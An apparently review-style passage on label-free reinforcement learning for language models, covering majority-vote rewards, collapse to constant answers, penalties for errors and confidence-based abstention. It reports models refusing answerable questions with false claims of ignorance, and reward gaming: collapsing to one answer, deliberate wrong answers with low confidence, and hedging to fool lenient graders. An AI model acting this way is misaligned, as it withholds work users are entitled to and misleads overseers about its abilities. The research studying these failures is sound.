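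The fall in accuracy suggests that Qwen2.5-3B collapsed to one output repeated across many questions, which would be right only by luck. If it had merely settled on its own early favourite for each question, its accuracy should have ended near that of its early majority votes. The experiment also helped the majority vote by using only training questions that the model had solved at least once and at most 15 times in 16 attempts. Rahman and colleagues needed the right answers to select these questions, so a developer without answers couldn't remove the questions the model never solved in this way.

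The first kind appears in Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), *From the Inside Out*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the problems of AIME 2024, an American maths competition, once with true answers as labels and once with majority votes. They tracked the share of answers that agreed with the most common one, which equals the average majority-vote reward. This share rose much faster with voted labels and soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy with voted labels rose from 7.5% to 22.1%, then levelled off at around step 125 without collapsing. The model trained on true answers reached 62.7%.

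That gap may exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by training on votes instead of true labels. Yang and colleagues used the same problems for training and testing, so the model trained on true labels may have learned some of the answers themselves. The timing is better evidence of a loss, since the accuracy of the model trained on votes stopped improving soon after its answers to the same problem stopped differing.

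*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Shafayat and colleagues (2025) for the finding that a model trained on majority votes can converge on a consistent but incorrect answer.

Visual answers can collapse too. In *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train a model that answers by generating a video. Asked to find the red suitcase in a picture, for example, it paints over the suitcase, and the painted pixels form a mask. They warn that if training rewards the model for producing masks that match, it may converge on empty masks, which always match. They give this as a reason for designing their reward differently, but don't claim to have observed this collapse.

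### When voted labels work nearly as well as true ones

Majority-vote rewards often work well, at least for a time. Yang and colleagues trained five models with voted labels and with true labels. The accuracies below are averages over three sets of maths problems. The last column is the gain from voted labels divided by the gain from true labels.

| Model | Before training | Voted labels | True labels | Share of the gain |
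|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 62.1% | 63.2% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.2% | 43.6% | 46.4% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.0% | 54.5% | 61.2% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 51.6% | 78.7% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7% | 32.2% | 44.8% | 38% |

Part of the explanation is that the most common answer is often right even when most answers are wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered across many different answers, the right answer still wins the vote, so the model drifts towards it.

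Voting can also produce correct rewards from a wrong label. In the last group of eight answers about the car, the label of 180 is wrong, but six of the eight rewards are still correct because six wrong answers earn nothing. According to Yang and colleagues, the developers of an earlier voting method called this a "lucky hit" and took it as evidence that voting gives useful negative feedback. Yang and colleagues instead see it as a major cause of rapid convergence and disappointing results.

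Both views can be right at different stages of training. While wrong answers are scattered, most of them don't match the label and correctly earn nothing. Once they agree, they all earn 1. In the car groups where 180 is the most common answer, six rewards are correct when 180 gets two votes, one when it gets five, and none when it gets eight. Early success with majority votes is therefore weak evidence of what longer training will do.

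The model's knowledge before reinforcement learning also matters. Rahman and colleagues trained the standard Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on majority votes, and it didn't improve. They then took its base version, trained it further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and taught it to imitate worked reasoning with correct final answers. This model improved substantially under the same reward. The extra mathematical text wasn't enough when the examples gave only final solutions and no reasoning. The reward added no information about which answers were right, so the improvement had to come from what the model had already learned.

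### Targets that don't move with the model

In these experiments, the model's own answers help determine the labels it has to match, so it can increase its reward by changing the labels. One solution is to freeze the labels before training begins. If the majority answer at that point is 0 for 5% of the questions, a model that switches to answering 0 everywhere would get an average reward of 0.05, instead of the 1 it would get if the labels changed with its answers. Frozen labels act as an informativeness condition, because a constant model can't match labels that differ between questions. But they also preserve any labeling mistakes, so the model can still settle on a wrong answer to a particular question.

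Ni and colleagues use fixed targets in their video experiments. They generate ten videos for each input and combine the answers, generally requiring nine of the ten to agree. They fine-tune the model on the combined answers, then compute new targets with the fine-tuned model, freeze them, and reward the model for matching them.

| Task | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
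|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object, or noticing its absence | 48.4% | 78.2% | 99.1% |
| Solving mazes | 59.1% | 66.1% | 95.6% |
| Painting the described object (overlap with the true region, out of 1) | 0.402 | 0.473 | 0.582 |

The rule for combining the answers explains part of the result. When the object was absent, the untrained model left the picture unchanged only 0.6% of the time. Otherwise it placed a marker, in a different place in each video. The rule counts scattered markers as evidence that the object is absent, and this was correct for 99.3% of the pictures without the object. The fixed targets could therefore contain an answer that the untrained model almost never gave and that a plain vote would not have produced.

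The rule for masks could itself produce an empty target. It keeps a pixel only if that pixel is painted in at least nine of the ten videos, so if a different region is painted in each video, no pixels remain. For fine-tuning, Ni and colleagues keep only masks whose share of the picture falls within a set range. If the minimum is above zero, this filter removes empty masks without requiring the object's location. It works like the earlier condition that an answer must exclude some possible outcomes.

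Training on fixed targets also seems to work when many of the targets are wrong. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true labels with the model's own most common wrong answer to the question. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models got worse once half were wrong, as did Qwen on a set of graph puzzles. The labels differed between questions and didn't change as the model changed, so a model that gave one answer to everything would have received little reward.

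A compromise is to let the targets change slowly. In one version of co-rewarding, the method that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues propose, a second copy of the model acts as a teacher and votes on the labels. After each step, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average of their old values and those of the model in training:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model

With α fixed at 0.99, for example, about half of the original teacher would remain after 69 steps. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues raise α during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. A sudden drift to one answer earns little reward, because the teacher hasn't changed much yet. But if the drift is gradual, the teacher can drift too. The slow teacher is therefore a weaker informativeness condition than a fixed list, but its labels can improve as the model does.

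### Rewording, diversity and exploration

Another version of co-rewarding uses two wordings of each question and labels each wording with the majority answer to the other. Suppose the model answers the first wording with 12 five times and 15 three times, and the second with 15 five times and 12 three times. Ordinary voting would reinforce 12 for the first wording and 15 for the second. Exchanging the labels rewards the three answers of 15 to the first wording instead of the five answers of 12, so the model can't settle on answers that depend on the wording.

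This turns the paraphrase requirement into a reward, so a model that replies 0 to both wordings of every question still gets a reward of 1 each time. Rewording is therefore not an informativeness condition. It can make a constant answer harder to reach, because the answer has to win the vote under both wordings, but it doesn't lower the reward for giving one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that both versions trained stably, without the collapse they saw in other label-free methods. Their accuracies for Qwen3-8B-Base on four sets of maths problems were:

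| Labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Majority vote on the other wording | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Other wording and slow teacher | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

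The repaired rewards did slightly better than a plain majority vote on three sets and slightly worse on the fourth. The large gain on GSM8K probably reflects better presentation of answers as well as better calculation, because the problems are school-level and the untrained model could already solve most of the harder MATH-500. The accuracies in the table give little reason to prefer the repaired rewards. Their main benefit is that they make it less important to stop training at the right moment, which helps a developer who has no answer key and so can't tell when accuracy starts to fall.

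Yang and colleagues target diversity directly by shrinking the updates from questions with very few distinct answers. Few means a tenth or less of the total number of answers, so with 32 answers, this affects questions with three or fewer distinct ones. Agreement then rose more slowly and levelled off well below the maximum possible. The average accuracy of the five models rose by between 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points, which is small compared with the 27-point gap between voted and true labels for Qwen2.5-7B.

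The method weakens the push towards agreement but doesn't reward disagreement. It has no effect on a question whose answers are all the same, since the updates from that question are already zero. It also slows learning on questions where the model is nearly always right. A constant model would still receive the full reward, so the method isn't an informativeness condition either.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues go further by adding an exploration bonus to a reward based on the model's reasoning. They divide the reasoning into steps and check which candidate answer the model gives the highest probability after each one. The reward is higher if the most likely answer matches the final one after most steps and the model settles on it early. The bonus is higher for steps to which the model gave a low probability, with a deduction when the model concentrates its probability on a few words.

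Adding the bonus raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on all seven tests, mostly by less than a point. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it helped on four tests and hurt on three. When the bonus was the only reward, both models did worse than before training. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 30.8% to 19.6%.

The bonus rewards variation whether or not it depends on the question, including the randomness that mutual information subtracts. The consistency reward doesn't require the answer to depend on the question either. If every attempt ends in 0, then 0 is the only candidate answer, and every step of the reasoning favours it by default. A model that wrote varied but irrelevant reasoning and then answered 0 to every question could receive both the bonus and the full consistency reward.

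## Training that penalizes errors and the drift to refusal

A developer with an answer key can reward correct answers and penalize wrong ones, instead of rewarding agreement. A model that answered 0 to every maths problem would then lose points on nearly all of them. But penalizing errors also makes refusing safer than giving a doubtful answer, and training can push a model into refusing every question, including ones it could have answered.

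### What the reward should teach

The usual reward is +1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. By Chow's rule, answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance of being right is above L ÷ (1 + L), which is 82% when L = 4.5.

Suppose L = 4.5, and the model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 25% of the time on hard ones. An answer to an easy question scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.725 on average, more than the 0 for refusing. An answer to a hard question scores 0.25 − 0.75 × 4.5 = −3.125 on average. Training should therefore make the model answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones.

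This works if the model can adjust its decision on each question separately. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che and colleagues prove that such a model ends up close to Chow's rule. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question, so training it to refuse hard questions can also make it refuse easy ones.

### A gate that decides whether to answer

Che and colleagues represent the decision to answer as a gate. The model gives each question a score v and answers with probability

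σ(v) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v))

A score of 2 means that the model answers 88% of the time, and a score of 0 means 50%. If answering earns m on average, the model's expected reward is σ(v) × m. Training pushes the gate in proportion to the slope of this reward, which is

m × σ(v) × (1 − σ(v))

The factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is largest at v = 0, where it is 0.25. It shrinks towards zero as the model becomes nearly certain either to answer or to refuse. A model that rarely answers gets little evidence about the reward for answering.

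As in majority-vote training, developers usually subtract a penalty with weight β for moving away from the original model. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same replies. If the gate's original score was v₀, the total push on the gate is

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The pull back towards the original model has the same shrinking factor as the push from the reward, so it weakens as the gate closes, which is when it is most needed.

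In the simplest case, every question has the same gate. If 20% of the training questions are easy and 80% are hard, the average reward for answering is 0.2 × 0.725 + 0.8 × (−3.125) = −2.355. The gate starts at v = 2, with β = 0.01.

| v | Chance of answering | Shrinking factor | Push from the reward | Pull back | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | −0.247 | 0 | −2.07 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | −0.589 | +0.005 | −1.18 |
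| −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | −0.042 | +0.001 | −0.042 |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.0003 | −0.0008 | +0.00003 | −0.0008 |

The pull back would equal the push toward refusal only at v = −233.5, where the chance of answering is less than 1 in 10¹⁰¹. The KL divergence between never answering and answering 88% of the time is 2.13, so at β = 0.01 the KL penalty for refusing everything is 0.02, while the gain is 2.07. For the penalty to outweigh the gain, β would have to be about 1, but Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range.

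The average reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only the reward will see steady improvement. Once the gate is nearly closed, v falls at a rate of about 2.355 × e^v. Solving this equation shows that after training time t, the chance of answering is about 1 ÷ (2.355t) and the average reward is about −1/t. Che and colleagues prove a similar result for a more flexible gate: the average reward rises towards zero roughly as −1/t while the model stops answering.

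Reversing the direction of the KL divergence would keep the pull from vanishing, but the model in this example would still end up answering only about 0.4% of questions.

### Three conditions for collapse

With a single gate for all questions, refusing everything really is the best the model can do. The more interesting case is a model that could tell easy questions from hard ones and would earn 0.145 on average by answering only the easy ones. Suppose it has a confidence signal φ between 0 and 1, and its score is

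v = c + kφ

The hard questions quickly push down c, which all questions share. The weight k, which separates easy questions from hard ones, grows only with the logarithm of training time. If c has fallen to −8, k has to exceed 8 before the model will answer even the questions it is surest of more than half the time. With enough training the model can start answering again, but the developer may stop long before then.

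Che and colleagues identify three conditions for this collapse:

- Answering everything loses points on average, because the model's average accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
- The decision on every question depends on a shared signal with a limited range.
- Refusing is an action that the model can choose during training.

In the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. When they lowered the penalty from 4.5 to 1 in a simulation, the model's average accuracy of 55% exceeded the new 50% threshold, and the model learned the best policy. When the penalty stayed at 4.5 but the signal had unlimited range, the model recovered by about step 10,000. With a limited range and a weak signal, a model that always chose its more likely option was still refusing everything after 10 million steps.

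The theorem does not cover ordinary Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, as Che and colleagues acknowledge. They extend their result from a gate to whole replies by assuming that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, but a Transformer uses the same parameters for both. It also has no separate adjustable offset like c that controls whether it answers. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real language models collapse in this way.

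### Questions silenced although the model could answer them

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions in three separate runs. To meet the first condition, they chose 80% of the questions from those the model got right 15–35% of the time and 20% from those it got right at least 90% of the time. Each reply had to begin with a symbol for either answering or refusing, so they could directly read the probability that the model would answer.

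They then tested the models on 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. Within ten training steps, the median chance of answering fell from 100% to less than 1%, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When forced to answer, the models were still right 94–97% of the time throughout training. For at least 432 of the 500 questions in each run, the forced answers showed with 95% confidence that the model was accurate enough for answering to have a higher expected reward than refusing.

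As a control, Che and colleagues repeated the training with the same questions but removed the reward's push from the hard ones. The median chance of answering the easy questions stayed at 100% in all three runs, so the push from the hard questions had caused the earlier models to stop answering the easy ones. In the collapsed models, the push from the reward was exactly 0 on a fixed test batch and the pull on the gate was less than one billionth. In the control, the reward's push was 108.

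The larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, in a single run. Its median chance of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then returned to 100% by step 7,943, which fits the predicted late escape. But the recovery was incomplete. The average chance was still only 65%, so the model must have kept refusing many of the easy questions.

These experiments use one family of models, with questions chosen to cause a collapse. They show that a Transformer can collapse in the predicted way, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

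### How normalization can erase the penalty

Unlike the majority-vote method in the previous section, these runs did not divide rewards by their standard deviation. That division causes another problem when a model rarely answers, because the size of the penalty, L, does not affect the score of a lone wrong answer in a group of refusals. Suppose a group of eight replies contains seven refusals and one wrong answer. With L = 4.5, the average reward is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer scores (−4.5 + 0.56) ÷ 1.49 = −2.65. With L = 1, the average is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, which gives the same score. If the one answer were right instead, it would score +2.65 in either case.

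Training therefore behaves as if L were 1 once groups rarely contain more than one answer. Che and colleagues point out that the threshold then drops to 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose. Training would push a model that is right 60% of the time to answer more often, though the intended threshold was 82%. As answers become more common, the true penalty takes effect again, so the chance of answering such a question settles at roughly one divided by the group size.

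A group of eight refusals gives the model no training signal, and neither does a unanimous majority vote. If the model has a 0.1% chance of answering each time, 99.2% of groups contain only refusals. Some developers discard these groups and sample again, but the model collapses just as far for the same number of sampled replies.

### A threshold penalty in school maths

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model could reason first and then end with either a number or "I don't know", so its refusals did not depend on a special opening symbol. Before training, it was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. Chow's rule therefore gives a threshold penalty of 0.701 ÷ 0.299 = 2.34. At the start of training, answering scores better on average than refusing only if the penalty is below this threshold.

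| Penalty | Multiple of the threshold | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Refusals after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | ¼ | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 | 90% | At least 99% in both runs |

The model refused 2% of the problems before training, so below the threshold it kept answering much as before. At four times the threshold, it refused almost everything, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts. On those problems, "I don't know" was a false claim of ignorance, and the subject matter gave the model no other reason to refuse.

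The run at 1.25 times the threshold is harder to explain from the starting accuracy alone. Answering lost points at first, but the model's accuracy on the training problems it answered passed the required 75% within 40 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between refusals replacing answers and answers becoming more accurate. With the largest penalty, accuracy reached only 77% and 80% in the two runs before the model stopped answering, short of the 90% needed.

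The rise in the model's accuracy on the problems it answered doesn't seem to come mainly from refusing hard problems, though such refusals can raise accuracy. It rose by a similar amount with the smallest penalty, when the model refused hardly anything.

Further evidence for the race comes from experiments on logic puzzles, in which an unsupported claim always earned a reward and an honest attempt earned one only if a program could verify it. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. This kept the average reward for honest attempts the same at the start, but the model could not raise it by improving. They ran nine matched pairs in which the unsupported claim earned a higher average reward at first. The model remained mostly honest in five of the nine runs with real checking, while all nine controls collapsed into unsupported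 claims.

This suggests starting with a mild penalty and increasing it once the model is accurate enough. On one set of puzzles, a model first trained on a more generous reward stayed at least 67% honest in three runs under a harsher one. Without that preparation, its honesty fell to 4–15%. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try this schedule on refusals, but they report that KARL, a 2026 method for training models to abstain, also has an exploration stage before it calibrates refusals. KARL's developers had found that a fixed reward made models refuse too much early in training, and that this persisted.

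### When rewarding refusals works

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for refusing instead of the penalty for errors. A right answer earned +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" earned r. Answering earns 2q − 1 on average if the chance of being right is q, so it pays when q is above (1 + r) ÷ 2. They trained two models on medical multiple-choice questions, with these results:

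| r | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: right, wrong, refused | Qwen3 4B: right, wrong, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

Before training, when the models could not refuse, Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen 68%. An accuracy below the threshold in the second column predicts that a run will end mostly in refusals. Granite's accuracy was above the threshold in the first two rows and below it in the last two. Qwen's was above it in every row, and Qwen never refused more than 41% of the questions.

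Refusing 78% of the questions may have been close to the best policy for that reward. Compared with answering everything, Granite gave up 32 right answers in every 100 questions and avoided 47 wrong ones. It would have been right on only about 40% of the questions it refused, and under that reward refusing was better whenever the chance of being right was below 50%. At r = 0.3, Granite refused too many questions. It had been right on about 71% of the questions it still answered at r = 0, so it probably should have kept answering those even with a threshold of 65%. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

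For Qwen, r = 0.3 gave a usable trade-off. Wrong answers fell from 33% to 10%, but the model also gave 20 fewer right answers per 100 questions. It still answered most of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong medical answer does.

On open-ended maths problems, Jha and colleagues found that Granite didn't learn to refuse. It almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were almost no refusals for the reward to reinforce. They then fine-tuned it to say "I don't know" to problems it had got wrong, before training it with the reward. This made refusals possible but also made the model less accurate. When the reward discouraged refusals most, the model answered 95% of the problems and got 27% of those right, compared with 50% originally. The share of refusals rose from 26% to 81% as the threshold moved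 from 20%, below the new accuracy, to 37.5%, above it. A developer who had compared the threshold with the original accuracy would have expected the model to keep answering.

Other methods have reduced false answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues discuss two of them, TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) and TIAR, a method for reweighting training updates (Pan and colleagues, May 2026). Both set the penalty at 1, so answering scores better on average than refusing when the chance of being correct is above 50%. Che and colleagues suggest that the models were probably accurate enough to avoid the first condition for collapse, because the developers selected the training questions or gave the models documents to consult. This explanation is plausible but untested. A penalty of 1 also avoids the normalization problem, because normalization makes every penalty act like 1.

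According to Bottman and Oblomkov, TIAR also differs in that its bonus for refusing depends on how often the model's sampled answers to the question are right. TIAR adds this bonus after normalization, so the bonus doesn't distort the group's average or standard deviation.

### Always answering and refusing afterwards

Che and colleagues propose removing refusal from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

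α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The last part is a Brier score, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. After training, the developer chooses a threshold and withholds any answer whose reported confidence falls below it. She can change the threshold without retraining.

If the true chance of being right is q, the push on the reported confidence c is 2(q − c), which does not vanish when c is near zero. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 5% gets an upward push of 1.8, whereas a gate at 5% has a shrinking factor of less than 0.05. This requires the confidence to be a number that training can adjust directly. If the model writes it as text, the choice among possible words brings back a similar shrinking factor.

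The reward for correct answers, α, also keeps a model from gaining by answering wrongly on purpose. With the Brier score alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 on average. It could earn a perfect 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. With α = 2, being right 30% of the time earns 0.6 + 0.79 = 1.39, while deliberate failure still earns 1. Che and colleagues show that α must be above 1 to remove the incentive to become less accurate, whatever the model's current accuracy.

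In a simulation where the best policy was to answer 47% of the questions, the model that reported its confidence answered 44% and the gated model answered none. Training on real questions gave these results:

| Model | Coverage before and after | Accuracy after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three runs | 47%, then 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one run | 42%, then 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

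Neither model drifted towards refusal, but the evidence that their reported confidence is informative is weaker. If a model answers 69% of questions correctly, reporting 69% confidence every time gives a Brier score of 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21. At 94% accuracy, reporting 94% every time gives about 0.06. The two models did about as well as this constant reporting would, if the accuracies and Brier scores in the table cover the same questions. Che and colleagues say the main limitation at both sizes was reading out the confidence, which they did with a small probe on the model's internal state. They have not tested confidence that the model states in words.

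### Ignorance, safety and hedging

A model that refuses gets a reward of 0 whatever its reason. Its chance of being right should determine whether it refuses for lack of knowledge, but a refusal for safety should depend on what someone could do with the answer. A model that is 99% sure how to make a weapon would answer if it relied only on a confidence threshold. Developers who score refusals this way therefore need a separate rule for dangerous requests.

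The earlier two-pass test, which repeats refused questions with an instruction to answer, can expose false claims of ignorance. It doesn't suit safety refusals, because a correct answer to a dangerous question doesn't make the refusal a mistake.

Published measurements show both too many and too few refusals for ignorance. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, covered more than 36 leading models at launch in 2025. Che and colleagues report that only three scored above zero. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked no lower than joint fourth, so most of the models answered too many questions that they got wrong.

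Released models can also refuse questions they could answer. When Che and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the option to refuse, before any penalty training, it answered only 51% of the questions it was able to answer, compared with 91% without the option. The effect was smaller when Jha and colleagues tested models on medical questions. With an added "I don't know" option, Granite refused 6.6% of the questions and Qwen refused 7.3%. For both models, right answers fell by about 2 percentage points and wrong answers by about 5, so roughly 30% of the refusals replaced right answers.

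A penalty for errors can also encourage hedging if the grader is lenient. Suppose a judge marks a hedge as right 5% of the time and as a refusal otherwise. The hedge then earns 0.05 on average, compared with 0 for refusing, and never incurs the penalty. With a penalty of L = 4.5, it also scores higher on average than an honest answer whose chance of being right is below 83%. Training would then replace refusals with hedges, and the drop in refusals would look like an improvement. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade, because a judge that gives credit for hedges also weakens the incentive to report confidence honestly.
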